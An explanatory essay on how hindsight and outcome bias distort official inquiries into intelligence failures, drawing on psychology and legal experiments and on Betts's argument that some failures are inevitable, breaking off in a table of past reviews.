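An inquiry's staff can't read everything an agency held, so they search for material that bears on the attack. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) describes a theory by Nestler, Blank and von Collani that people think in much the same way, looking mainly for facts that fit an outcome once they know it.

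Wikipedia's article on the Fukushima nuclear power plant in Japan is a good example because researchers can compare its old versions. The version from just before the disaster of March 2011 did not suggest that an accident was coming, but the version from eight weeks after it strongly did. According to von der Beck, the difference came mainly from facts that were known before the disaster but had not been in the article, such as the risks of that type of reactor. Wikipedia requires verifiable sources and a neutral point of view, and an author can follow both rules while adding only facts that point to an accident. An official inquiry can make the same mistake even if it checks every document for accuracy.

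Staff then usually do the first ranking of the documents, and their choices affect what commissioners can conclude. Fischhoff found with his Gurkha passage that people who know an outcome change their minds about which facts were relevant. Suppose an analyst received 400 reports in a month and 8 of them bore on the coming attack. If staff pass 40 reports to the commissioners, including those 8, then 20% of the commissioners' file points to the attack, compared with 2% of what the analyst read. Even a commissioner with no hindsight bias would overestimate how clear the evidence had been.

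### Working out what people believed

Documents often leave out how likely an analyst thought an attack was. Heuer noted that CIA estimates rarely gave numerical probabilities, so an inquiry has to ask people to remember what they thought.

In the experiment on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, which Heuer describes, Fischhoff and Beyth had 119 people estimate the probabilities of 15 possible events on each trip. Three to six months later, 84% remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. People also remembered giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened, but this error was smaller. Both errors were smaller after only two weeks, which is a reason to interview analysts early, as Colby wanted to do in 1973.

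Memories can also shift when nobody knows the outcome. In March 2014, days after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared, von der Beck asked people how likely they thought various explanations were. A year later the aircraft was still missing. The 42 people who gave their current opinion put the likelihood of a technical failure at 50% on average, up from 20% the year before. Another 58 tried to reproduce their original answers and remembered saying 41%, on average, when they had said 21%. Witnesses at an inquiry may likewise remember having believed whatever explanation is popular when they testify, even if the inquiry has not yet established anything.

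Policymakers are also unreliable witnesses about what they learned from the reports, and one who says they contained nothing new may sincerely believe it and be wrong. Heuer described an experiment by Fischhoff in which about 320 people answered 75 factual questions from almanacs and encyclopedias, giving the probability that each answer was right. One group then received 25 new questions with the correct answers marked, and had to respond as they would have without the marks. They gave the correct answer a higher probability than they reasonably could have without help on 19 of the 25 questions in one run and 20 of 25 in another.

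After a missed attack, an inquiry could therefore hear from analysts who remember being more worried than they were, and from policymakers who remember the reports as less informative than they were. These accounts would conflict even if everyone were honest, and dated documents are the best check on both.

Most participants in these experiments had no connection with intelligence. Heuer thought the results would apply to analysts too, partly because experts, including intelligence analysts, had behaved like students in similar psychological tests. He also asked several analysts to recall numerical estimates they had given on two subjects. He reported that the results tended to support the experiments' findings, but were not clear-cut and came from a test run in far from ideal conditions. He expected the biases to be even stronger among professionals whose careers and self-esteem depend on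 being right. That is plausible, but his small test is weak evidence for it.

### Judging whether people acted reasonably

Once an inquiry has settled what people knew, it has to judge what they did. Outcome bias can affect this judgement even when everyone agrees on how likely the outcome was. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested outcome bias separately from hindsight bias by giving people the probabilities.

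In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates judged 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to operate. The man recovered in one version and died in another. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The table gives the average ratings for the seven pairs of cases that differed only in how they ended.

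| Decision | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Physician orders a test too inaccurate to affect treatment | 1.15 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
| Physician picks one of two equally good tests, which indicates disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 | 1.23 |
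| Physician picks the same test, which indicates disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 | 1.13 |

The average difference was 0.70 points. Students rated the decision with the good outcome higher in 44.3% of the comparisons and the one with the bad outcome higher in 9.3%, and gave both the same rating in the rest. Since each student saw both versions of a case, many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports the same bias in a preregistered replication with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version.

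In Baron and Hershey's later experiments, students said, when asked, that outcomes should not affect their evaluations, but their evaluations were affected anyway. Baron and Hershey suggested that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that would make the decision good or bad. After a patient dies, the 8% risk looks like a stronger argument against surgery than it did before. In the same way, a missed attack draws attention to the reasons for issuing a warning and away from the reasons against it, such as the cost of mobilising forces.

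When the person who made a decision knew things that the judge does not, a bad outcome may be a sign that the person ignored something. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by telling the students everything the decision-maker knew. An inquiry usually has less information, but the more complete its records are, the less it should infer from the outcome. If officials have hidden or destroyed records, it can reasonably infer more.

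Lawyers have studied the same problem because negligence trials take place after the harm. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* explains that jurors are supposed to judge whether a defendant's conduct was reasonable at the time, but outcome bias leads them to assume that people who cause accidents have been careless. American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A defendant who does not take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of an injury without it, and L is the loss the injury would cause.

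Under this formula, a small bias can change a verdict. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs $50,000 and would prevent a loss of $1 million. Failing to take it is negligent if the probability of the loss is above 5%. If a fair estimate is 3%, the defendant acted reasonably. Fischhoff's students on average nearly doubled the odds of an outcome they knew about. The same shift would raise the estimate from 3% to almost 6%, and the defendant's reasonable decision would be judged negligent. Grabo's remark about dispersing the fleet at a 10% chance of attack rests on the same kind of comparison.

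*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested the effect of hindsight on 76 Stanford undergraduates, who listened to a recording of about 30 minutes with slides. In the recording, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to employ an operator in winter, when no ships used the river. The operator could raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood. One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. A second group heard the same evidence as a trial, and also learned that the city had not hired an operator, that a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, and that the flood had damaged a bakery, whose owner was suing. This group had to hold the city liable if a flood had been probable enough to justify hiring the operator. Both groups received a threshold probability derived from Hand's formula.

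In Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of the planning group would have hired the operator, while 56.9% of the students who knew about the flood thought the city should have done so. With 76 students in total, these percentages match 6 of 25 and 29 of 51. The gap of 33 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 54 points.

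Jurors may also have felt sorry for the bakery, or been more willing to hold a city liable than planners were to spend the city's money. But students who knew about the flood gave higher estimates of its probability, so hindsight bias was probably at least part of the cause.

The 51 students included a third group, whose judge told them about the influence of hindsight and instructed them to consider other possible outcomes. Their answers did not differ significantly from the ordinary jury's. With about 25 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it gives little reason to trust commissioners who say they have been careful about hindsight.

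Ordinary citizens can also be influenced by knowing the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski cite a study by Casper, Benedict and Perry (1989) in which students and adults called for jury service considered a lawsuit over an allegedly illegal police search. Participants sympathised more with the plaintiff when the search had found nothing than when it had found damning evidence against him, although what the police find does not affect whether a search was legal.

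### Writing the narrative

The people who write an inquiry's report explain how events led to an outcome they already know. Von der Beck gave 176 people the same 11 invented newspaper articles about a dam in Spain and had them write a Wikipedia-style article about it, alone or with others. Half of them knew that the dam had collapsed. Three raters, who did not know which writers had this information, judged from 1 to 5 how strongly each article suggested that a disaster was likely, inevitable and foreseeable. Articles by writers who knew about the collapse averaged 2.49, and the others averaged 1.92. Writing together made no difference to the bias.

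The difference remained even though the writers were told to follow common Wikipedia guidelines. It was moderately large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, though even the informed writers' articles fell below the middle of the scale. Writers who personally thought the disaster had been more likely or more inevitable also wrote articles that suggested it more strongly.

A narrative can then influence its readers. In another experiment by von der Beck, 135 people read about a hydroelectric power station in Russia. Some also learned that it had had an accident, and some of those read its Wikipedia article, which earlier research had found to contain hindsight bias. People who read the article thought the accident had been more inevitable than people who only knew that it had happened. They also rated it as more likely and more foreseeable, but those differences were not significant.

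Von der Beck then had 446 people from six countries read a version of the Fukushima article from either before or after the disaster. Those who read the later version rated the disaster about 1.2 points more likely on an 11-point scale, and also more foreseeable, but not more inevitable. In a further study of 144 people, American readers of the later version rated the disaster's likelihood at 7.80 on average, compared with 6.69 for American readers of the earlier one. The averages for Vietnamese readers, 5.19 and 4.88, did not differ significantly. It is therefore unclear which beliefs a biased narrative changes, or in whom, but in several of these comparisons it added to the effect of knowing the outcome.

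Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, note that an earlier study found hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles about disasters but not in those about other kinds of events, such as elections. Disasters create a particular demand for explanation, and so do surprise attacks. The Wikipedia results are therefore more of a warning for an inquiry into an attack than for political history in general.

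### The Iraq Inquiry and the 9/11 Commission

The Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war is a useful case because its members denied relying on hindsight. Jervis replies that the whole inquiry had to be built on it, and he applies this to Tony Blair, the prime minister, as well as to the intelligence agencies. If Saddam had turned out to have active weapons programmes, Jervis thinks, Blair's exaggeration of the intelligence and his bypassing of standard procedures would have seemed like normal ways to handle a crisis. If Iraqis had greeted the troops as liberators and managed a peaceful transition, people would not have seen the lack of planning as a major failure, although Jervis adds that it still would have been one.

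Jervis therefore does not think the inquiry's criticisms were simply products of hindsight. The outcome led people to notice the faults and treat them as serious, but some of the faults existed whatever the outcome. The planning failure is the clearest example. Jervis writes that British and American intelligence agencies correctly judged that Iraq would be very hard to govern after Saddam, but that this did not influence the leaders. When Chilcot presented the report in 2016, he similarly rejected Blair's claim that nobody could have known the difficulties in advance, because people had explicitly identified risks such as internal strife before the invasion.

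Hindsight probably contributed more to the inquiry's most widely reported conclusion, that the war was not a last resort because Britain had not exhausted the diplomatic options. Jervis questions whether a state ever exhausts them, since it can always negotiate, even after an attack. More inspections would have come closer to revealing what Saddam was doing, but in Jervis's view they could never have proved that he had disarmed. Readers who know that Iraq had little left to disarm will find the case for waiting stronger than a minister could have in March 2003.

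The US commission on the September 11 attacks was more open about the problem. Its 2004 report has a chapter called "Foresight—and Hindsight", which acknowledges "the benefit and the handicap of hindsight" and quotes Wohlstetter on how clear signals become after an event. The commissioners wrote that, before judging others, they had asked themselves whether insights that now seemed obvious would have been meaningful at the time.

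This is a more accurate description of their position than the British denial. But setting the outcome aside is close to what Fischhoff's students and the Duluth jurors tried to do, mostly without success. The commissioners were better protected against hindsight when they used a standard that predated the attack. In the decades after Pearl Harbor, the US government had developed methods for warning of a surprise attack, including imagining how an enemy might strike and then looking for signs of preparation. The commissioners concluded that officials had not really tried these methods against terrorists who might use aircraft as weapons. Anyone can check that claim against the files without estimating how likely the attack was. Hindsight may still have led the commissioners to pick aircraft, rather than some other means of attack, as the test.

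### Showing that a failure was foreseeable

Officials can also use hindsight bias as an excuse for missing events that really were foreseeable. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, points out that courts have not systematically considered what an outcome can reveal about how likely harm was beforehand or how good a decision was. Hedden makes a similar argument. However, a reviewer who wants to show that analysts should have known better needs stronger evidence than the attack itself.

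A mistake that is visible in dated documents, whatever happened later, is one good kind of evidence. In the Iraq case, Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, considered credible a source's description of glass spheres filled with poison gas, while noting that they closely resembled a fictional weapon in the film *The Rock*. The resemblance was a reason for further checks whether or not Iraq had such weapons. Jervis also asks why neither country's agencies reconsidered their estimates in the last month before the war, when Saddam was cooperating with the inspectors and they were finding no weapons programmes. He concluded from his own study of the American agencies that their officers had realised by the end of 2002 that war was coming whatever they said, and had essentially stopped doing serious, unbiased work. He only conjectures that the same was true of the British.

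Heuer suggested that overseers ask themselves whether the opposite outcome, had it occurred, would have been predictable from the information available. A reviewer who could write an equally convincing report explaining why the evidence had pointed to peace should conclude that the evidence did not settle the matter. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies in which thinking about other outcomes reduced hindsight bias without removing it, although their own attempt to reduce it this way did not work. Asking Heuer's question may help a reviewer be fairer, but other people cannot tell whether it has worked.

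A more convincing test is to give the evidence to people who don't know how things ended, as Kamin and Rachlinski did with their planning group. If three-quarters of these readers would have made the same decision as the officials, a finding of negligence is hard to defend. A reviewer can also give readers versions of the case with different endings. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) took a case from a database of English homicide investigations and gave groups of doctors versions that ended in a suicide, a homicide or no incident. For a famous attack, a reviewer would have to disguise the case or find readers who did not recognise it.

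A written prediction from before the attack is also evidence that someone could have foreseen it, but it is much weaker evidence if its author had often predicted attacks that never came. Even without such a prediction, officials may have been negligent, because under Hand's formula a precaution that imposes little burden can be worth taking against an unlikely danger. A reviewer who calls them negligent should state how probable the attack was on the evidence available at the time, and how great the burden of acting on that evidence would have been, so that others can check whether the conclusion depends on knowing that the attack happened.

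## Betts's argument that intelligence failures are inevitable

A reviewer who has corrected for hindsight still needs to know how often a competent agency misses an attack. If competent agencies never missed one, every miss would be somebody's fault. Richard Betts, a political scientist later at Columbia University, argued that even the best agencies will sometimes fail. He had worked for the Senate committee that investigated US intelligence in the 1970s and, briefly, as a junior member of the National Security Council staff. He made the argument in "Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable" (*World Politics*, 1978).

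### The argument in outline

The article's conclusion is narrower than its subtitle. Betts concludes that organisational solutions to problems of analysis and communication cannot prevent strategic intelligence failures. He has four main premises:

1. The evidence about an adversary is ambiguous.
2. Analysts' judgements of that evidence are ambivalent.
3. The reforms that governments adopt after a failure decay.
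4. Leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them.

In *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?*, Trujillo (2012) explains how the first two premises work. Analysts may have too little evidence, too much, or evidence that conflicts. If they simplify it, leaders don't learn how uncertain the estimate is, but if they convey all the uncertainty, leaders fall back on intuition. Analysts who hedge to be safe also tell leaders little that is new and let them quote whichever part of the estimate supports their policy.

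Betts gives the example of the Vietnam War, in which the CIA was criticising the results of bombing before the Tonkin Gulf crisis of August 1964 but sometimes issued more hopeful assessments too. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, brought one of the hopeful assessments, dated June 28, 1965, to the president's attention.

Reforms decay because they take time, effort and money, and the people who use intelligence stop supporting new procedures if they see no practical benefit. Betts quotes the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who thought that knowledge takes priority in the long run only in organisations that exist to produce it, such as universities. In other organisations, Wilensky wrote, maintaining authority and settling departmental rivalries eventually matter more.

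The premises imply that every crisis carries some risk of failure and that no reorganisation can eliminate it. Over enough crises, failure becomes almost certain. Betts didn't put numbers on this, but if an agency had a 5% chance of failing in each of 200 serious crises, it would fail about 10 times on average, and the chance of it never failing would be less than 1 in 20,000.

### Why Betts puts most of the blame on decision makers

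Betts wrote that the most crucial mistakes have come most often from the decision makers who read the intelligence, occasionally from analysts, and seldom from collectors of raw information. He thought that leaders' preconceptions do more damage than gaps in the evidence, because leaders discount warnings that contradict what they already believe. He also thought that analysis and decision influence each other so closely that nobody can separate intelligence failure from policy failure.

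Wirtz (2024) gives a later example in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*. In July 1990 Charles Allen, the US national intelligence officer for warning, issued a "warning of war" memorandum about Iraq's build-up on the Kuwaiti border and took satellite images to the National Security Council. He gave his warning about eight days before the invasion, but President George H. W. Bush's administration took no action to prevent it.

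The claim that leaders are mostly to blame appeals to intelligence officers. Kitchens quotes it in *Crisis and Intelligence*, an article published by the CIA, when discussing what obstructs the use of good analysis. Its appeal doesn't make it wrong, but the evidence for it, like the evidence for Grabo's claim about dissenters, leaves out the warnings that leaders were right to dismiss. Betts's own footnotes include an example of a false alarm. The Israeli command thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October, but the attack came in October.

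Other writers put more weight on organisation. A 2007 review in The American Interest, by a friend and colleague of Betts's, discusses *Sharpening Strategic Intelligence* by Richard Russell, who worked at the CIA for nearly two decades. Russell describes both the agency's spies and its analysts as bureaucratic and stuck in old practices. He wants it to hire more people with doctorates, cut layers of middle management and stop using the time it takes to recruit spies as an excuse. The reviewer adds from his own experience that the analytical side felt more like a newsroom than a university, because it rewarded getting bits of information to policymakers quickly.

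The attacks of September 11 provide some evidence for this view. In July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent, wrote a memorandum warning about the number of men from the Middle East at flight schools in Arizona. Wirtz recounts that it circulated within FBI headquarters but never reached the FBI director, the White House or the CIA. Closed-minded leaders therefore can't explain the failure to act on it.

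But top officials did know about the general threat. Trujillo, who applies Betts's theory to the attacks, cites the president's daily brief of August 6, 2001, which indicated that an attack was likely. He concludes that the failure was mainly one of policy. He also notes that the government had increased its vigilance against terrorism before the turn of the millennium but did not do so again in the summer of 2001.

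In his book *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007), Betts repeated that failures occur more often among the users of intelligence than among its producers. Yet Dujmovic (2007), in a CIA journal review also titled *Enemies of Intelligence*, reports that Betts thought the main intelligence failure before September 11 was that the agencies had collected too little unambiguous information. Betts likewise attributed the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons more to collection than to analysis. These views can be compatible, since leaders might not have acted on better information anyway. Still, in the decade's two most prominent cases, he traced the intelligence failure to the collectors, although he had earlier said that collectors seldom made the worst mistakes. An analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point of Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 looks for failures both among political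 leaders and in the agencies' collection, analysis and dissemination.

### Six remedies and their costs

In 1978, Betts examined six popular remedies for intelligence failures. He judged each one either impractical, because leaders have too little time, or a mixed blessing, because it creates new problems while solving old ones.

Worst-case analysis means assuming an adversary intends the most dangerous thing the evidence allows. Since most evidence is compatible with an attack, an agency using it will warn on weak evidence. If the invented agency described earlier lowered its threshold from 2 to 0, it would catch about 9 of the 10 attacks instead of 3. But half of the 990 quiet periods also score above 0, so false alarms would rise from 23 to 495. An attack would follow fewer than 2% of its warnings, compared with 11.5% before.

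Betts objects, in Trujillo's summary, that if an agency treats every threat as serious, all threats look equal and people become less sensitive to the real ones. This could cancel the benefit of lowering the threshold for warnings. Suppose leaders acted on every warning at the old threshold, but on only a third of the warnings at the new one, chosen more or less at random. They would then respond in time to about 3 attacks in 10, as before, but would also respond to about 165 false alarms.

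Under multiple advocacy, leaders hear competing assessments from people who believe in them. The political scientist Alexander George, who proposed it, specified that no participant should have a large advantage in power, influence, competence, information, analytic resources or bargaining skill. Betts replied that a government can distribute resources and include people in the discussion, but can rarely equalise the rest by design. If it did, wrong arguments would gain as much strength as right ones. A non-expert leader would then have to decide between disagreeing experts, and could easily choose the view that suited an existing policy.

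Devil's advocacy means assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes a little-known attempt by US agencies to set up such a programme after the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel. Because everyone knows the advocate was assigned to disagree, listeners can dismiss a sound objection as part of the routine, and may later be less receptive to someone who disagrees sincerely. The role can also make a far-fetched idea look respectable.

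Betts nevertheless recommended something similar in 2007. He wanted any major estimate to include the views of a generalist known for "exceptional thinking", who would argue that the adversary might break with past behaviour. He was responding to cases such as the Soviet Union's deployment of missiles in Cuba in 1962, when specialists judged correctly what a cautious Soviet leadership should do, but the leadership did something else. The generalist needs enough standing that colleagues can't dismiss the argument as eccentric. This may work better than an appointed contrarian, but a generalist who has to argue for a surprise in every major estimate will usually be wrong, so colleagues may learn to discount the argument.

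Consolidation means merging agencies or putting them under stronger central control so that somebody sees all the evidence, but it removes competing analysis. When a US commission proposed in 2005 that the agencies create more centres to bring information together, Betts objected that these would weaken competition, become large bureaucracies and form new barriers to the flow of information. Rivalries between agencies also tend to return after a merger. Betts warned that cutting many layers of bureaucracy would remove something useful along with the waste.

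Reforms after one failure can also undo the reforms that followed another. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Print Enemies of Intelligence* (2007), a critical review, gives an example from Betts's book. After the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was exposed as a spy, overseers urged tighter limits on who could see information about secret operations. About a decade later, the main recommendation after September 11 was that agencies should share more information.

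Sanctions and incentives should, in theory, make analysts more honest and attract better ones. But because the evidence is ambiguous, a manager who sees that an estimate was wrong can't easily tell whether the analyst was careless or made a reasonable judgement, and outcome bias will encourage the harsher conclusion. Analysts who expect this have a reason to hedge. Penalties can also have unintended effects. The reviewer in The American Interest writes that analysts faced serious consequences if they seemed to be bending their work to please policymakers, but nothing comparable if their work was irrelevant. Many of them therefore answered safe questions that nobody was asking.

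Changing incentives sometimes helps. Betts accepted the criticism that promotion standards in the US armed forces had penalised intelligence officers, which led competent people to avoid the work. He wrote that the services had corrected this by the early 1970s, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had not.

Betts used the term "cognitive rehabilitation" for teaching people to recognise their own preconceptions. He regarded leaders as the main source of error, so this remedy addresses the problem most directly, but he thought it impractical because leaders have little time for reflection. Even as a low-level staff member of the National Security Council, Betts never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work. In 2007 he added that legislation cannot change how people think. No reform can guarantee the arrangement that, according to Trujillo, Betts considered ideal, in which an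 intelligence director who is both a real analyst and a gifted politician serves a president who wants long and unconventional briefings.

The aftermath of the October 1973 war shows the limits of reorganisation. Betts lists the changes proposed for Israel alongside arrangements the United States had already made.

| Proposal for Israel | US counterpart |
|---|---|
| A special intelligence adviser to the prime minister | Director of Central Intelligence |
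| A stronger research department in the foreign ministry | State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research |
| More autonomy for non-military intelligence | CIA |
| New rules for passing raw intelligence to researchers and ministers | Procedures for routing intercepts from the National Security Agency |
| A restructured military intelligence service | Defense Intelligence Agency, created in 1961 |
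| A central evaluation unit | Office of National Estimates |

US agencies also failed to foresee the war, so these arrangements didn't guarantee success. But it's unclear how far the last row applies to October, because the United States replaced its Office of National Estimates in 1973. More importantly, a single failure isn't enough to tell whether an arrangement makes failures less frequent.

Even simple advice about how to read intelligence can help prevent one failure and contribute to another. A Senate committee criticised leaders for relying on the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis, a habit that had contributed to a US failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. Betts pointed out that the failure of October 1973 had come largely from trusting finished analysis, which played down the risk of war, instead of the raw warning signs.

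### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable only in the sense that some will occur. Other people who call them inevitable may mean that no particular failure was avoidable or that reform is useless, and it is easy to confuse these claims.

Betts wrote in 1978 that barriers to accuracy "will make some incidence of failure inevitable", though he allowed that marginal reforms may reduce the probability of error. In 2007 he wrote: "The awful truth is that the best of intelligence systems will have big failures." In his later book he favoured incremental changes over radical ones, because a reform always has drawbacks but only sometimes brings benefits.

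*Intelligent Design*, an essay on US intelligence reform, also calls failures inevitable, but because the job involves looking for information that is extremely difficult to obtain. On this argument, failures would be inevitable even if leaders were perfectly open-minded. Betts's argument does not depend on that difficulty and would hold even if the necessary information were usually available.

Even if Betts is right, particular failures may have been avoidable. His claim that leaders often dismiss correct estimates suggests that some were, because those leaders could have listened. It can be certain that some failures will happen even though somebody could have prevented each one. Similarly, a city can be sure that it will have some car accidents next year, but a driver who goes through a red light is still at fault.

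Wirtz describes how Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence in 1973, had access to secret taps on the Egyptian telephone network but never activated them. Zeira was convinced that Egypt would not attack without air superiority, and he didn't want to risk the taps being discovered. He let other officials believe that the system was working and had detected nothing. They learned the truth from the commission that investigated the war. Nobody knows whether the taps would have revealed the attack, but Zeira was wrong to mislead the government about them either way. A reviewer can establish this without estimating how likely war was. Even if intelligence failures are inevitable, that doesn't excuse what he did.

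On other occasions Betts defended the people who got it wrong. He called the 2002 US estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction "the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available". That is a judgement about one body of evidence, so a critic has to answer it by examining that evidence. The reviewer in The American Interest, for example, agreed with the conclusion but thought the estimate was worded much too confidently. Like Jervis, he thought the agencies should have lost confidence as UN inspectors kept finding nothing.

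Reform can be useful even if some failures are inevitable, because it can make them less frequent. Suppose a reform cuts an agency's risk of failing in a crisis from 5% to 2.5%. Over 200 crises, the agency will fail about 5 times on average instead of 10, which could save thousands of lives. The chance of at least one failure is still about 99%, so anyone who asks only whether failures still happen will conclude that nothing has changed.

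The American Interest's reviewer called Betts a fatalist but conceded that it isn't easy to show he is wrong. That is partly because every new failure supports his modest claim that some failures will occur, and no run of successes could refute it. His more contestable claim is that easy improvements will help only marginally and that improvements that would help more are hard to make. Testing this would require comparing failure rates before and after reforms. The surprise attacks he cites, including Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, the Korean War and October 1973, can show that failures persist, but not how common they are.

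Counting all the agency's correct and incorrect judgements wouldn't be enough either. Betts found some reassurance in the fact that people notice failures and overlook many daily successes. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Book Review Enemies of Intelligence* (2008) similarly observes that most people would hardly have noticed if the authorities had arrested the September 11 hijackers months earlier. But one of Betts's footnotes shows how misleading a high success rate can be. A British Foreign Office official, who supposedly served from 1903 to 1950, boasted that worriers had predicted war to him every year, and that he had denied it each time and been wrong only twice. He missed both world wars, yet he was right in about 96% of years.

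### Tolerance for disaster

Betts ended the 1978 article by recommending tolerance for disaster, warning that expecting perfection makes reform worse. Dujmovic makes the same point about a "zero defects" standard, and notes that Betts wanted policymakers to set priorities and accept an occasional disaster as a fact of life. They can't demand both a single agreed assessment and a wide range of opinions, or cut resources and still expect the agencies to cover the whole world.

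People who will not tolerate disasters press for visible change. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, each public failure leads to calls for reorganisation, less red tape and more money, with little study of what these would achieve. *Intelligent Design* attributes such calls to a need to blame bad events on a specific, fixable problem, and mocks the idea that a new organisational chart frightened Osama bin Laden.

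Betts also thought that how ambitiously a government tries to control events abroad should depend partly on how pessimistic it is about its knowledge. A government that expects to be surprised should prefer policies that can survive a surprise. Tolerance in this sense is compatible with holding individuals responsible. Dujmovic stresses that Betts did not mean to excuse intelligence officers and wanted them to press unwelcome news on leaders.

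Officials could still use the argument as an excuse. An agency that fails twice as often as it must can truthfully say that some failures are inevitable, and Betts's argument gives no way to tell how many are.

### Are failures still inevitable?

Wirtz returned to the question in 2024 and described a paradox in Betts's work. Analysts will always have some accurate signals before a major failure, but failures are still inevitable. Scholars have therefore spent decades looking for ways to use those signals better. According to Wirtz, the belief that accurate information is always available began with the congressional investigation of Pearl Harbor, which concluded that officials could have anticipated the danger to Oahu.

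The belief is probably true, but it is less informative than it seems, because the same search would turn up alarming reports from many quiet weeks. Wirtz makes the related point that if accurate signals precede both successes and failures, their presence can't explain why some warnings succeed and others fail.

Some scholars reply that the quality of signals varies, and that leaders do act when a warning is specific enough. They argue this partly by comparing failures with successes, such as Pearl Harbor with the US victory at Midway six months later. Wirtz doubts that signal quality explains why leaders act in some cases and not others. Allen's warning about Kuwait was specific and early, and leaders still didn't act. An adversary may also plant clear and compelling evidence to deceive. Wirtz thinks leaders' receptivity to warnings matters more, including whether the warning reaches the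 person who can act and whether that person accepts responsibility for acting.

Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott, whose work Wirtz discusses, look for the cause of intelligence failures in individual leaders, citing paranoia, narcissism and a need for certainty. Before the German invasion of 1941, Stalin surrounded himself with flatterers and treated warnings as provocations, which made honest reporting dangerous. Wirtz finds this explanation convincing but concludes that it adds to the reasons failure is inevitable. If disaster depends on who is in charge, reorganising an agency will do little to prevent it.

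Officials often assume that acting on a warning means mobilising forces or starting a war. Wirtz's most practical suggestion is that they could instead make modest changes to alert levels, surveillance or diplomacy, which might lead an adversary to doubt that an attack would still be a surprise. Leaders might be more receptive to uncertain warnings if they could respond to them with small steps.

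The invented agency shows how this suggestion weakens Betts's objection to worst-case analysis. By Grabo's reasoning about the fleet at Pearl Harbor, a fully effective response that costs 10% as much as the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of attack exceeds 10%. The average warning at the agency's original threshold barely justifies that response, and the average warning at the low threshold doesn't. But a response that costs only 1% as much as the attack would be worthwhile even at the low threshold. An agency could therefore use a low threshold for cheap precautions and a high one for mobilisation. Frequent false alarms would still make people less attentive, and cheap precautions may prevent less. Wirtz himself concludes that failure remains inevitable but that governments can make it less likely.

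### What one miss can show

An agency will miss some attacks whatever warning threshold it sets, so a miss is stronger evidence of a fault if a competent agency would rarely have missed the same attack.

At its original threshold, the invented agency misses about 69% of attacks even though it makes no mistakes. Suppose a careless agency loses some of its reports, so that its evidence before an attack scores 1.0 on average instead of 1.5. It misses about 84% at the same threshold. If a reviewer thinks she is equally likely to be looking at either agency, learning of a single miss should raise her probability of carelessness only from 50% to about 55%. If the attack was so obvious that a careful agency would miss it 5% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time, the probability should rise to about 91%. So a reviewer first has to establish how hard the attack was to detect, and hindsight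 distorts that judgement.

Betts was therefore sceptical of post-mortems. According to the reviewer in The American Interest, he considered them rare and futile, and more often a search for villains than a way to improve practice. Panels of distinguished outsiders tend to be superficial because they don't know the work, and panels of experts tend to be biased because they have ties to the people they are examining. He also criticised panels for often assuming that if analysts did something and failed, doing the opposite would have succeeded, and would succeed next time.

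The intelligence failures on September 11 and Iraq show why that inference is dangerous. Before September 11, analysts did not connect scattered evidence that might have revealed the plot. On Iraq, they drew a strong conclusion from weak evidence. A panel that studied only September 11 might tell analysts to be quicker to see a pattern, while one that studied only Iraq might tell them the opposite.

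## Which intelligence errors are investigated, and why

A panel can compare September 11 with Iraq only because governments investigated both, and they seldom investigate a false alarm like Iraq. The table below lists the main reviews of each event so that readers can check the common claim that only missed attacks lead to inquiries.

| Event | Type of error | Main reviews | Who ordered them | What triggered them |
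|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Miss | Roberts Commission (1941–42); joint congressional committee (1945–46) | President Roosevelt; Congress | About 2,400 Americans died |
| Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel, 1973 | Miss by Israel | Agranat Commission | Israeli government | Heavy losses and public anger |
| The same attack | Miss by US agencies | First of Colby's post-mortems | Director of Central Intelligence | A war that US analysts had thought unlikely |
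| Cyprus crisis and Indian nuclear test, 1974 | Misses | Later post-mortems in the same programme | Director of Central Intelligence | Both events surprised Washington |
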